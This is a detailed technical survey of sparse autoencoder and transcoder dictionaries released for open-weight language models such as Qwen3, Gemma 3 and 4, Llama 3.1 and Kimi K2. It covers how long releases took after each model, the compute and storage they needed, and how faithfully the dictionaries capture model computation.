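All 544 dictionaries in Qwen-Scope are SAEs on the residual stream, with none for attention or MLP outputs. Qwen-Scope has no transcoders, so researchers can't draw an attribution graph with it alone. Only the SAEs for Qwen3.5 27B were trained on activations from an instruction-tuned model. Alibaba Cloud says the training data was half a billion tokens. EleutherAI had used about 17 times as much for its one finished SAE for Llama 3 8B.

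Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so the delay for the three Qwen3 models was 365 to 394 days. SemiAnalysis dates the first Qwen3.5 model to 16 or 17 February 2026. The 27B and 35B followed later that month, a delay of 61 to 73 days, and the 2B and 9B came out in March, a delay of 30 to 60 days. The same team trained the same kind of dictionary for both generations, so training time can hardly explain the extra ten months for Qwen3. More likely, the project started long after Qwen3 came out.

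Qwen3 also had public transcoders, which may have come much sooner. Michael Hanna and colleagues made them for the circuit-tracing library that Anthropic announced in 2025. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists them among the public sets it used. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues credit Hanna and Ameisen with the sets for the 4B, 8B and 14B models. An attribution graph needs a transcoder at every layer, so these sets are probably suites too.

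The Qwen3 transcoders are hard to date because Neuronpedia's entry for the circuit-tracing transcoders has no date. That entry, too, is listed below the set from September 2025, so if it included the Qwen3 transcoders from the start, the first Qwen3 suite took at most about six months, half as long as Qwen-Scope. But the entry also covers other models, and Hanna and colleagues may have added Qwen3 later.

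Another group at Alibaba trained SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs at all three sites in every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and for the residual stream in the first nine layers of the 8B. When the paper came out in June 2026, the group promised the weights "in the coming months". We count the wait until weights are public, so the paper alone doesn't end it.

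The newest suite is also for Qwen3. On 9 November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) released a CLT for all 36 layers of the pre-trained Qwen3 8B. It has 32,768 latents per layer and activates 360 latents per token across all layers combined. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, wanted to compare ways of training CLTs, for which the model's age hardly matters. The release came 558 to 587 days after Qwen3, but Qwen3 8B already had at least one suite, so this gap is a poor measure of how long outsiders had to wait. It shows how long people go on building tools for a familiar model.

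### Gemma 4

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*) but does not seem to have published a Gemma Scope suite for it. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's product page and Google's documentation still presented Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, as the current suite. Neuronpedia's list had no Google suite for Gemma 4 in mid-October, 195 days after the model's release. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority before it released Gemma Scope 2, which may be part of the reason.

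Independent developers moved quickly. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* announced SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, made by a small company called Light of Baldr. The post is undated but was online by 4 May, at most 32 days after the model's release. Each dictionary has 43,008 latents. Kruger puts the weights at 104 GB, about what 60 complete dictionaries would take up at four bytes per number, so the set appears to include all the latents rather than a selection.

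It is harder to tell how good the set is. Kruger gives no reconstruction error and no number of training tokens. The company had two language models label 50 latents in each layer, then tested the labels on new text, and only 35.8% held up. (Reporting that figure at all is to Kruger's credit.)

A second set, *gemma-loupe* (2026), by the Hugging Face user rhizomatous, covers all 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, a 5.1-billion-parameter model. It was online by 16 May, at most 44 days after the model. It has one residual-stream SAE per layer, each with 49,152 latents, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. The set leaves out the layers that process images and sound.

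The best-known Gemma 4 dictionaries are a partial release by David Chanin and the group Decode Research. Neuronpedia lists them under May 2026 on its E4B page and June 2026 on its E2B page, so they came out between 29 and 89 days after the models. The release includes dictionaries for layer 30 of the 31B model and three layers of the E4B.

The E4B dictionaries were trained on the pre-trained model, and *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it* (Tawfeek, 2026) found that they failed completely on the chat version. The FVU was about 1,000 at layer 7 and about 70 at layer 35, the best of the three layers, whereas guessing the average activation would have scored 1. Tawfeek then trained the dictionaries further on the chat model's activations, which brought the FVU down to between 0.13 and 0.19. This took about 25 million tokens per layer, roughly a fortieth of the billion used in the original training.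 A table of release dates would not show that the chat model needed this extra training, because it would list Gemma 4 E4B as already having dictionaries.

### DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Olmo 3

Some prominent models have received only partial suites. DeepSeek released R1, a very large model trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. About three months later, Goodfire published two SAEs for it, both at the same layer.

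The Fudan group built its Llama Scope R1 dictionaries for a smaller model than R1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Neuronpedia gives no release date for them, but their place on its list suggests they came out before autumn 2025.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Neuronpedia (2025) lists residual-stream SAEs for it by Andy Arditi, an independent researcher, under September. The delay was longer for Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025. Neuronpedia's entries for the 7B model (by Chanin) and the 32B model (by Bartosz Cywinski) are undated but appear between entries from May and June 2026, which would make the delay five to eight months. Chanin's SAEs for Qwen3.5 appear in the same part of the list.

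### The full count

The table continues the count from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Where a date is only an upper limit, so is the delay.

| Model | Released | Dictionaries (maker) | Published | Delay in days | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Two SAEs (Goodfire) | April 2025 | About 90 | Partial: one layer |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | January 2025 | Llama Scope R1 (Fudan) | No date | Unknown | SAEs, layers not established |
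| Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 | Matryoshka SAEs (Chanin and others) | Probably by September 2025 | At most 213 | Suite: residual stream |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | 19 December 2025 | 263–293 | Suite: three sites, transcoders |
| Gemma 3 270M | August 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | 19 December 2025 | 110–140 | Suite: three sites, transcoders |
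| Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B | April 2025 | Transcoders (Hanna and others) | No date | Unknown | Probably suites: transcoders |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | 30 April 2026 | 365–394 | Suite: residual stream |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | CLT (ByteDance and others) | 9 November 2026 | 558–587 | Suite: CLT |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | SAEs (Arditi) | September 2025 | At most 60 | Residual stream, layers not established |
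| Olmo 3 7B, 32B | November 2025 | SAEs (Chanin; Cywinski) | Probably May or June 2026 | 152–241 | SAEs, layers not established |
| Qwen3.5 27B, 35B | February 2026 | Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | 30 April 2026 | 61–73 | Suite: residual stream |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 9B | March 2026 | Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | 30 April 2026 | 30–60 | Suite: residual stream |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | SAEs (Light of Baldr) | By 4 May 2026 | At most 32 | Suite: one SAE per layer |
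| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 April 2026 | gemma-loupe (rhizomatous) | By 16 May 2026 | At most 44 | Suite: residual stream, text layers |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 April 2026 | SAEs (Chanin, Decode Research) | May or June 2026 | 29–89 | Partial: three layers |

### Why an average misleads

A single number would summarize the table poorly, even for Qwen-Scope alone. Its seven models waited about 195 days on average, using the midpoint of each delay's range, but none waited between 73 and 365 days. The average mostly reflects how many older models Alibaba chose to include.

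Models without a suite are a bigger problem, because they have no delay to include in the average. Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, and only the 8B has a known suite. The family's average is therefore 96 days, even though the 70B and 405B models seem to have gone more than 800 days without one. If one of them got a suite tomorrow, the average would rise to more than 450 days, which would look like a slowdown even though coverage had improved.

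Medical trials have the same problem when they end while some patients are still alive. Statisticians keep those patients in the data with a survival time of "at least" so many days, and often report a median, which needs exact times only for the shorter half. Two of the three Llama 3.1 models still have no public suite, so the median wait for the family is more than 800 days. The median for Qwen3.5 is barely defined, because Alibaba released open weights in eight sizes and Qwen-Scope covers four of them. It leaves out the two largest, with 122 and 397 billion parameters.

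Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a year and a half later Neuronpedia listed no dictionaries for it. The largest open-weight model with a known suite appears to be the 35B version of Qwen3.5. Above that size there are only partial releases, such as those for Llama 3.3 70B, R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

Missing records push the other way. Neuronpedia's list in October 2026 still lacked both of the all-layer Gemma 4 sets, although they had been online for about five months. Someone may well have uploaded a suite for a model that looks uncovered, and the true first date for some models in the table may be earlier than the one given. (The Matryoshka set for Gemma 3 1B is an example of how easily that can happen.)

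Including partial releases would lower the average wait, because some, such as EleutherAI's for Llama 3.1 8B, come within weeks. Partial releases used to come quickly and full suites slowly, but that pattern has weakened. Goodfire took about three months to cover a single layer of R1, while Light of Baldr covered every layer of a 31B model in about a month.

### Does any trend survive?

Basic suites probably arrive sooner than they used to. In 2024 an outside group took 96 days to cover every layer of an 8B model, and in 2026 outsiders did it for two Gemma 4 models in 32 and 44 days or less. These are only three cases, and the newer sets are much smaller. Llama Scope has about 21 million latents, compared with 2.6 million in the Gemma 4 31B set and 1.7 million in gemma-loupe. The Fudan group averaged 2.7 dictionaries a day over its 96 days, and Light of Baldr averaged about two, or somewhat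 more if it published before 4 May. The shorter waits may therefore be due more to the smaller size of the suites than to faster work.

Broad suites, with several sites and transcoders, show no such improvement. The wait was 34 days for Gemma 2 9B, which got three sites but no transcoders, 96 days for Llama 3.1 8B, and about nine months for most of the Gemma 3 family. Part of that increase comes from the size of the task, since Gemma Scope 2 covered ten models at every layer, counting chat versions, and the first Gemma Scope covered two. A researcher who wanted only Gemma 3 4B still had to wait for the whole set. No model released in 2026 appears to have a suite this broad. Google is apparently not making one for Gemma 4, and it isn't clear who else will make one.

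## What work fills the time between a model and its suite?

To build a suite, a team has to adapt its code to the new model, run billions of tokens through it, save or stream the activations, and train dictionaries at every site. It then evaluates, labels and publishes the dictionaries. The computing is expensive, but a team with enough machines can do most of it in parallel. The longest waits probably depend more on when the team started, how many people it had and how long it took to publish.

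### Adapting the code to the model

A team's code has to copy the right vector out of each layer while the model runs, and new models often change the layer layout. Gemma 2, for example, rescales its vectors at the start and end of every attention and MLP sublayer, so "the MLP output" could mean the vector before or after the second rescaling. Lieberum and colleagues used the vector after the second rescaling. One of them, János Kramár, wrote a library called Mishax to adapt the team's existing code to the newest Gemma models.

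Other adjustments depend on the activations themselves. In Gemma 2, their typical size varies between layers and sites by a factor of a hundred or more. The team divided each site's activations by a fixed number to give them all the same average size, so that it could reuse one set of training settings across sites. When the Qwen team built *Qwen-Scope*, it discarded extremely large activations to keep training stable. Most of these came from Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, often from the first token of a text.

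### Storing the activations

In Llama 3.1 8B, a token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation at a single site takes up about 8,000. Google's activations were larger still, because it stored every number in 4 bytes instead of 2. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and the team trained most of its dictionaries on 8 billion tokens. For one site in one layer, that comes to

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ TiB}$$

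(A tebibyte, or TiB, is about 10% more than a terabyte, and a pebibyte, or PiB, is 1,024 TiB.) The same sum for every site gives:

| Model | Numbers per activation | One site in one layer | Sites × layers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 67 TiB | 3 × 26 = 78 | 5.1 PiB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 104 TiB | 3 × 42 = 126 | 12.8 PiB |

The total is 17.9 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues give about 100 TiB for one site of the 9B model and about 17 PiB for everything. The difference is probably due to rounding, since starting from 100 TiB gives 17.2 PiB. The project stored about 20 PiB because the team used 16 billion tokens for its widest dictionaries, covered a few layers of the 27B model and kept some spare data.

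Saving so much data makes sense if the team will use it many times. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one pass of the 9B model over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, but a dictionary with 131,072 latents has only 0.94 billion parameters, so training it takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Running the model again for every dictionary would have taken about three times as much compute as training the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. They add that generating activations during training can be better for a team that lacks fast disks or already knows its exact training settings.

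Gemma Scope 2 needed about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as its predecessor. If McDougall and colleagues again used 8 billion tokens and 4 bytes per number, activations from the three sites in the five pre-trained models would take about 60 petabytes, half of that for the 27B model. The MLP inputs that transcoders need would add about a third to that total. Chat data and extra tokens could plausibly make up the rest.

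### Sweeping the sparsity and training

Researchers training a JumpReLU dictionary choose the penalty λ but learn the resulting L0 only after training. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained each dictionary with an average of about five values of λ.

A training step for a dictionary with 131,072 latents used 4,096 tokens and took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training on eight billion tokens takes almost 2 million steps, or about 24 hours. The 9B model has 126 dictionaries of this width, each trained at five sparsity levels, for a total of 630 runs. These would take 21 months on one group of eight chips but about a month on twenty groups, so the elapsed time depends mostly on how many chips a team can get.

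To keep up with those 45-millisecond steps, a single run also has to read more than a gibibyte of activations per second from disk. The team set up shared servers that read each site's data once and passed it to all the runs training on that site. If a run crashed or fell behind, the servers reread the data and sent it the batches it had missed.

Gemma Scope used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, or over 6 × 10²² operations. One pass of the 2B and 9B models over the text would account for less than 1% of that, so almost all of it must have gone into training dictionaries. The easiest way to reduce the compute a suite needs is therefore to train fewer or narrower dictionaries. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed the penalty so that it grows with the squared distance from a target L0. This let them aim for a particular sparsity, and at most layers they trained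 dictionaries at only two sparsity levels, with about 10 and 100 active latents.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has decoder matrices from each layer to all later ones, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers. A CLT for Gemma 3 27B would have more than five times as many decoder matrices as the one for the 1B model, and each would be larger because the model's activations have 5,376 dimensions instead of 1,152. With the same number of latents per layer, it would have about 26 times as many decoder parameters.

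The arithmetic grows in the same way if the program multiplies every matrix in full. McDougall and colleagues avoided most of that work with code that skips inactive latents, so the arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The parameters still had to fit in memory, so the team split the decoder matrices across many chips. They limited how many chips worked on separate batches, because those chips had to exchange updates for all the parameters they shared.

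The team also initialized the CLTs from the finished single-layer dictionaries instead of from random numbers. Those dictionaries had been quicker to train because many could run at once. The team first tried joining their latents together, but this picked near-duplicates from different layers. It then worked forward from the earliest layer, and each time it chose a latent, it removed the most similar ones from later layers. Training began with a high L0 and lowered it to the target over 50,000 steps. Even so, only the two smallest models got CLTs.

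### Llama Scope's cheaper method

He and colleagues generated activations during training instead of storing them in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B to fill a buffer in memory, then trained the SAE on vectors drawn from it in random order. Whenever the SAE had used half of the buffer, they refilled it and reshuffled the contents. Shuffling matters because activations from the same document resemble one another, and an SAE learns little from a batch of near-copies. With this method, a team can train SAEs for an 8B model on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

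He and colleagues estimate that storing the activations first would take about 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 MB per second. The 2 TB estimate seems low for a long run, because it covers only about 240 million tokens at one site of Llama 3.1 8B. Storing activations at that site for 8 billion tokens, the number used for most of Gemma Scope, would take about 65 TB even at 2 bytes per number. The buffer therefore probably saves more disk space than their comparison suggests.

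The drawback is that the model had to process the text twice, once for each of the two widths the team trained at every site. Five sparsity levels would have required much more processing, but the team used only one, with 50 active latents. It let far more latents be active at the start and reduced the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. Without this, many latents stayed inactive for about a third of the run.

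### Evaluating, labelling and publishing

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss by running the language model on about 2 million tokens per dictionary, or roughly 4 billion for the whole release. This evaluation took little work compared with the training.

Labelling is cheap per latent, but there are tens of millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated method. It collects passages that activate a latent, shows 40 of them to a language model and asks for a short description. At the paper's figure of $200 per million latents, labelling all 21 million in Llama Scope would cost about $4,200.

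Checking the labels costs more than writing them. In a common test, a language model reads a label and a mix of passages, then predicts which passages activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 to label 540 latents, including $45 for checking. At that rate, checked labels for Llama Scope would cost nearly $2 million. This is a rough estimate because the price depends heavily on which language model does the work, but it helps explain why publishers often check only a sample. He et al., for example, had GPT-4o describe and rate a few hundred latents.

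Rare latents are also hard to label. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a wide dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of its latents never activated, which left nothing to base a label on. Using longer passages or text closer to the training data reduced that share.

The last job is building a viewer that shows each latent's label, the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Most publishers leave this to Neuronpedia, which hosts over five terabytes of this data and lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Labels and viewers don't have to delay a release, since people can use the weights without them, as the first users of Llama Scope did.

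### A trillion-parameter model in one night

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token (Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from one of the model's layers. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for simple code, processing the 3 billion tokens Goodfire chose would have taken 347 days.

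Goodfire instead modified SGLang, a program that companies use to serve language models to many users at once. To run fast, SGLang packs tokens from unrelated texts into one batch, cuts long texts into chunks and spreads the model over eight graphics processors (GPUs), which makes activations hard to trace. Goodfire had to record which text and position each activation came from, then sort the mixed batches back into separate texts. It copied the residual stream at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their results, so it didn't have to assemble the vector from pieces. The program first copied activations to spare GPU memory and moved them out in the background, so that writing to disk didn't slow the model.

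The modified program processed 14,000 tokens per second on one node, a machine with eight GPUs. Ten nodes processed 3 billion tokens in six hours, which would have taken one node about 60 hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 kilobytes per token.

A full suite would be much harder. The model has 61 layers, so saving the residual stream at every layer would take about 2 petabytes, and each node would have to write more than 9 gigabytes per second to keep up. The team would also have to train 61 dictionaries instead of one.

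Goodfire trained an SAE on Kimi's activations and used it to change the model's reasoning while it was still writing. In a live demonstration on the podcast Latent Space, someone switched a latent for Gen-Z slang on and off. However, Goodfire doesn't appear to have published the SAE's weights. Its Hugging Face page lists six models, including dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 and two Llama models, but nothing for Kimi. Neuronpedia had no Kimi model either when it listed its collection in or after August 2026. The Kimi dictionary therefore doesn't count even as a partial release.

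Goodfire published its account on 25 February 2026, more than three months after the model came out. The six-hour run was a small part of that time. Goodfire doesn't say how long it took to modify SGLang or when it began.

### Causes of delay besides computing

Google's upload dates show that its interpretability team had early access to Gemma 2 2B. An early start on Gemma 2 9B is only an inference. The *Gemma Scope* paper credits Arthur Conmy with leading "early access", but this probably means letting outside testers try the dictionaries.

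The effect of staffing is harder to judge. Google DeepMind gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and the author lists are consistent with that. Gemma Scope had ten authors, while Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite, had six, and McDougall did most of the work. Nobody at Google has said that the lower priority or the smaller team caused the nine-month wait for Gemma 3. The smaller team also had existing training code to build on.

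There is only weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their MLP weights, wait longer for SAEs on the residual stream. They have a residual stream like any other transformer, and *Qwen-Scope* used one training process for mixture-of-experts and dense models and released the dictionaries together. Goodfire's page lists an SAE for one layer of gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, last updated three days after OpenAI released the model. The architecture may still delay transcoders, which would have to imitate a whole set of experts and the part that chooses between them. None of the mixture-of-experts suites has transcoders, but there is no documented case of a team trying to train them and being delayed.

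Model size is a better-documented obstacle. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes running the 671-billion-parameter R1 at scale as an engineering challenge, and the company used its own inference software to do it.

Review before release takes time. Lieberum and colleagues thank outside testers and those who helped connect the release to Gemma and Hugging Face, and they credit Neel Nanda with coordinating the people needed for the launch. They don't say how long this took. The only sign of a long review for Gemma Scope 2 is the paper's September date, which is weak evidence.

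Goodfire's Llama dictionaries are a clearer case of a delay between finishing a suite and publishing it. Goodfire was already using them in its paid service when it released the weights. The company gave no reason for the 18-day gap, but training can't have caused it.

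## How much of a model's computation do the dictionaries capture?

A published dictionary usually reproduces most of the activity at its site, but the part it misses affects the model's predictions, and these errors build up when a researcher uses many dictionaries at once. It is also unclear how many latents correspond to anything in the model. Dictionaries trained with different widths or random starting points learn different sets of latents. In 2026, two groups showed that partly random dictionaries, or the model's own neurons, can score nearly as well as fully trained dictionaries on several common tests.

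### Fidelity at one site

He et al. replaced the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50. This raised the model's loss by 0.162. If the loss is in nats, as is usual for language models, the model assigns about 15% less probability to the correct next token on geometric average. The loss rose by only 0.090 for the instruction-tuned model, but He et al. think this may be because predictions on chat text are less sensitive to errors.

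Lieberum and colleagues plotted fidelity against L0 for Gemma 2 instead of giving one score per dictionary. FVU was about the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream, which carries everything that later layers receive. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. But in Llama Scope, the residual-stream dictionaries generally did best on both sparsity and fidelity. He and colleagues suspect that a single sublayer's output contains only a small part of some features, so learning from it is noisy. Nobody has tested whether the model or the training method explains the difference.

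Fidelity also depends on the text. Of the datasets Lieberum and colleagues tested, the Gemma 2 dictionaries did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings, probably because they were trained mostly on English. Reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens and then rises quickly, so tests on short prompts understate a dictionary's error on longer text. Llama Scope was trained on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and its reconstruction error was 12% higher in the last part of 8,192-token documents.

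Transcoders matter most for tracing circuits, but results on how well they capture computation are mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, they raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs with the same L0, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible causes, including a mistake in one of the two implementations. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3 8B has an average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 27%, with an average of ten active latents per layer. FVU is highest in the middle layers. When every layer had exactly ten active latents, it was 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the number vary between layers, while keeping the average at ten, lowered FVU in those five layers by less than two percentage points.

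Readable latents are weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. Using an automated test on Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved fidelity but hardly changed readability. Human raters who judged latents from three layers of Gemma 2 9B saw little difference in readability between JumpReLU, TopK and a third SAE design. In a manual check of Llama Scope, about 10% of the sampled latents had no discernible pattern. That check covered only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, so the weaker activations could be harder to interpret.

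### Many dictionaries at once

All the delta losses above come from inserting one dictionary into an otherwise intact model. Suppose a researcher inserts a residual-stream dictionary at every layer instead. The dictionary at layer ℓ adds an error $e_\ell$, and the later layers transform that error before the next dictionaries add their own. For small errors, the total at the last layer *L* is roughly

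$$\delta_L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} J_{\ell \to L}\, e_\ell$$

where $J_{\ell \to L}$ is the matrix that describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects layer *L*.

This estimate assumes for simplicity that the layers pass errors on unchanged and that the stream's variance stays constant. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up. In a 26-layer model, an FVU of 4% at each layer then gives a total of 104%, which is worse than guessing the average activation. If the errors all point the same way, their lengths add up instead, and an FVU of 0.15% at each layer is enough to reach 100%.

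This calculation shows how errors build up but doesn't predict how large they become in a real model. A second dictionary may reproduce the first one's output easily, because that output is already a sum of a few directions. But the second dictionary was trained on clean activations, so it may handle distorted ones badly. Transcoders disturb the residual stream less than residual-stream SAEs do, since they replace only what an MLP adds to it. Attribution graphs avoid the build-up by giving each error its own node, but nobody can say what an error node means.

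### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that the dictionaries' error is far from the random noise that a researcher could ignore. They ran Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries on about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map from each activation to the dictionary's error on 150,000 of them, and tested the map on the rest. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A second linear fit predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Dictionaries apparently fail to cover whole regions of the activation space. These failures persist as dictionaries get wider, mostly on the same tokens.

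Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

- **Absent features**, which a wider dictionary would learn.
- **Linear error** that, if the measured trend continues, remains at any width.
- **Nonlinear error**, which no linear map of the activation predicts.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error hardly changed as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 to a million latents at a fixed L0. In other layers it shrank slightly. The nonlinear error also raised the model's loss, roughly in proportion to the error's size.

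Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error separately. The SAE for the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. A slower, more thorough encoder reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear part, but it made the description of every token longer.

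### Splitting and rival sets of units

Broad latents split in wider dictionaries partly because splitting reduces the sparsity penalty. For example, a narrow dictionary can describe texts in ten languages on ten subjects with 20 latents, one for each language and one for each subject, using two per text. A wide dictionary has room for 100 latents, one for each combination, such as "French legal text", and uses only one per text, which is sparser but adds no new concepts.

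Wider dictionaries learn some new features. He et al. found a latent for Brexit in their wider dictionary, while the nearest latent in the narrow one responded to historical movements in general. They count this as a new feature, but Brexit is a historical movement, so the latent could equally be a finer version of the narrow dictionary's latent. Engels et al. cite earlier work that found both latents missing from smaller SAEs and finer versions of existing latents in larger SAEs.

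In their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning basic parts that any good dictionary of a model would have to include. Without such units, the 21 million latents in Llama Scope are not a count of the model's concepts, and a circuit drawn with one dictionary may look different with another. Switching off one latent for a concept may leave several narrower ones active.

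### A comparison with random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that a dictionary has learned the model's features. They began with artificial data, building each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so each could in principle recover every direction.

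In the first version, all the features were equally common, and a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU and two other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reached an FVU of about 0.33 but recovered almost nothing. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the second version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000, which is closer to real text. TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. FVU was about 0.29 for all four designs, even though TopK found several times as many features as the others.

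Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. One restricted version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

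The table gives approximate scores. The FVU scores are for JumpReLU SAEs, and the other rows are for BatchTopK SAEs. The last three rows give accuracy at matching text to a latent's description, accuracy at detecting a concept from a single latent, and success at editing one fact without disturbing others.

| Test | L0 | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
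| FVU (lower is better) | 160 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Matching descriptions | 160 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Detecting concepts | 225 | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 160 | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |

The near-ties come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point equals 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the random start and *u* can be learned freely at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large by comparison and could capture real structure. When the decoder was completely random, FVU nearly tripled.

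The encoder determines when a latent activates, and both frozen-decoder versions could still learn their encoders, so it is not surprising that their latents were readable. With a random encoder, fewer than a third of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

The concept-detection result is harder to dismiss. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance, and picking the best one afterwards favors these chance matches. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and that seems right. They trained their own dictionaries on about a sixteenth of the text that Google used for most of Gemma Scope, so their numbers may not apply to the published suites.

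### A comparison with single neurons

Researchers train dictionaries because single neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested how much transcoders differ from neurons. Their paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, covers 13 open transcoder sets for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

In these models each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. With "gate" weights $w_g$ and "up" weights $w_u$, its value is

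$$a = \sigma(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

where σ here is a smooth relative of the ReLU. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction, $w_u + w_g$ if its value is positive and $w_u - w_g$ if it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated every neuron as two units, one for each sign, and kept only the strongest 50 or so on each token. This turns the MLP itself into a narrow transcoder without any dictionary training.

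They called a transcoder latent a neuron feature if both its encoder and decoder directions closely matched those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such latents were a minority of every dictionary but produced much of the activity. These figures are for a layer two thirds of the way through each model:

| Transcoders | Share of latents that match a neuron | Share of activations from those latents |
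| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Hanna and others, Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Hanna and others, Qwen3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama Scope, 32,768 latents | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama Scope, 131,072 latents | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| CLT, Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

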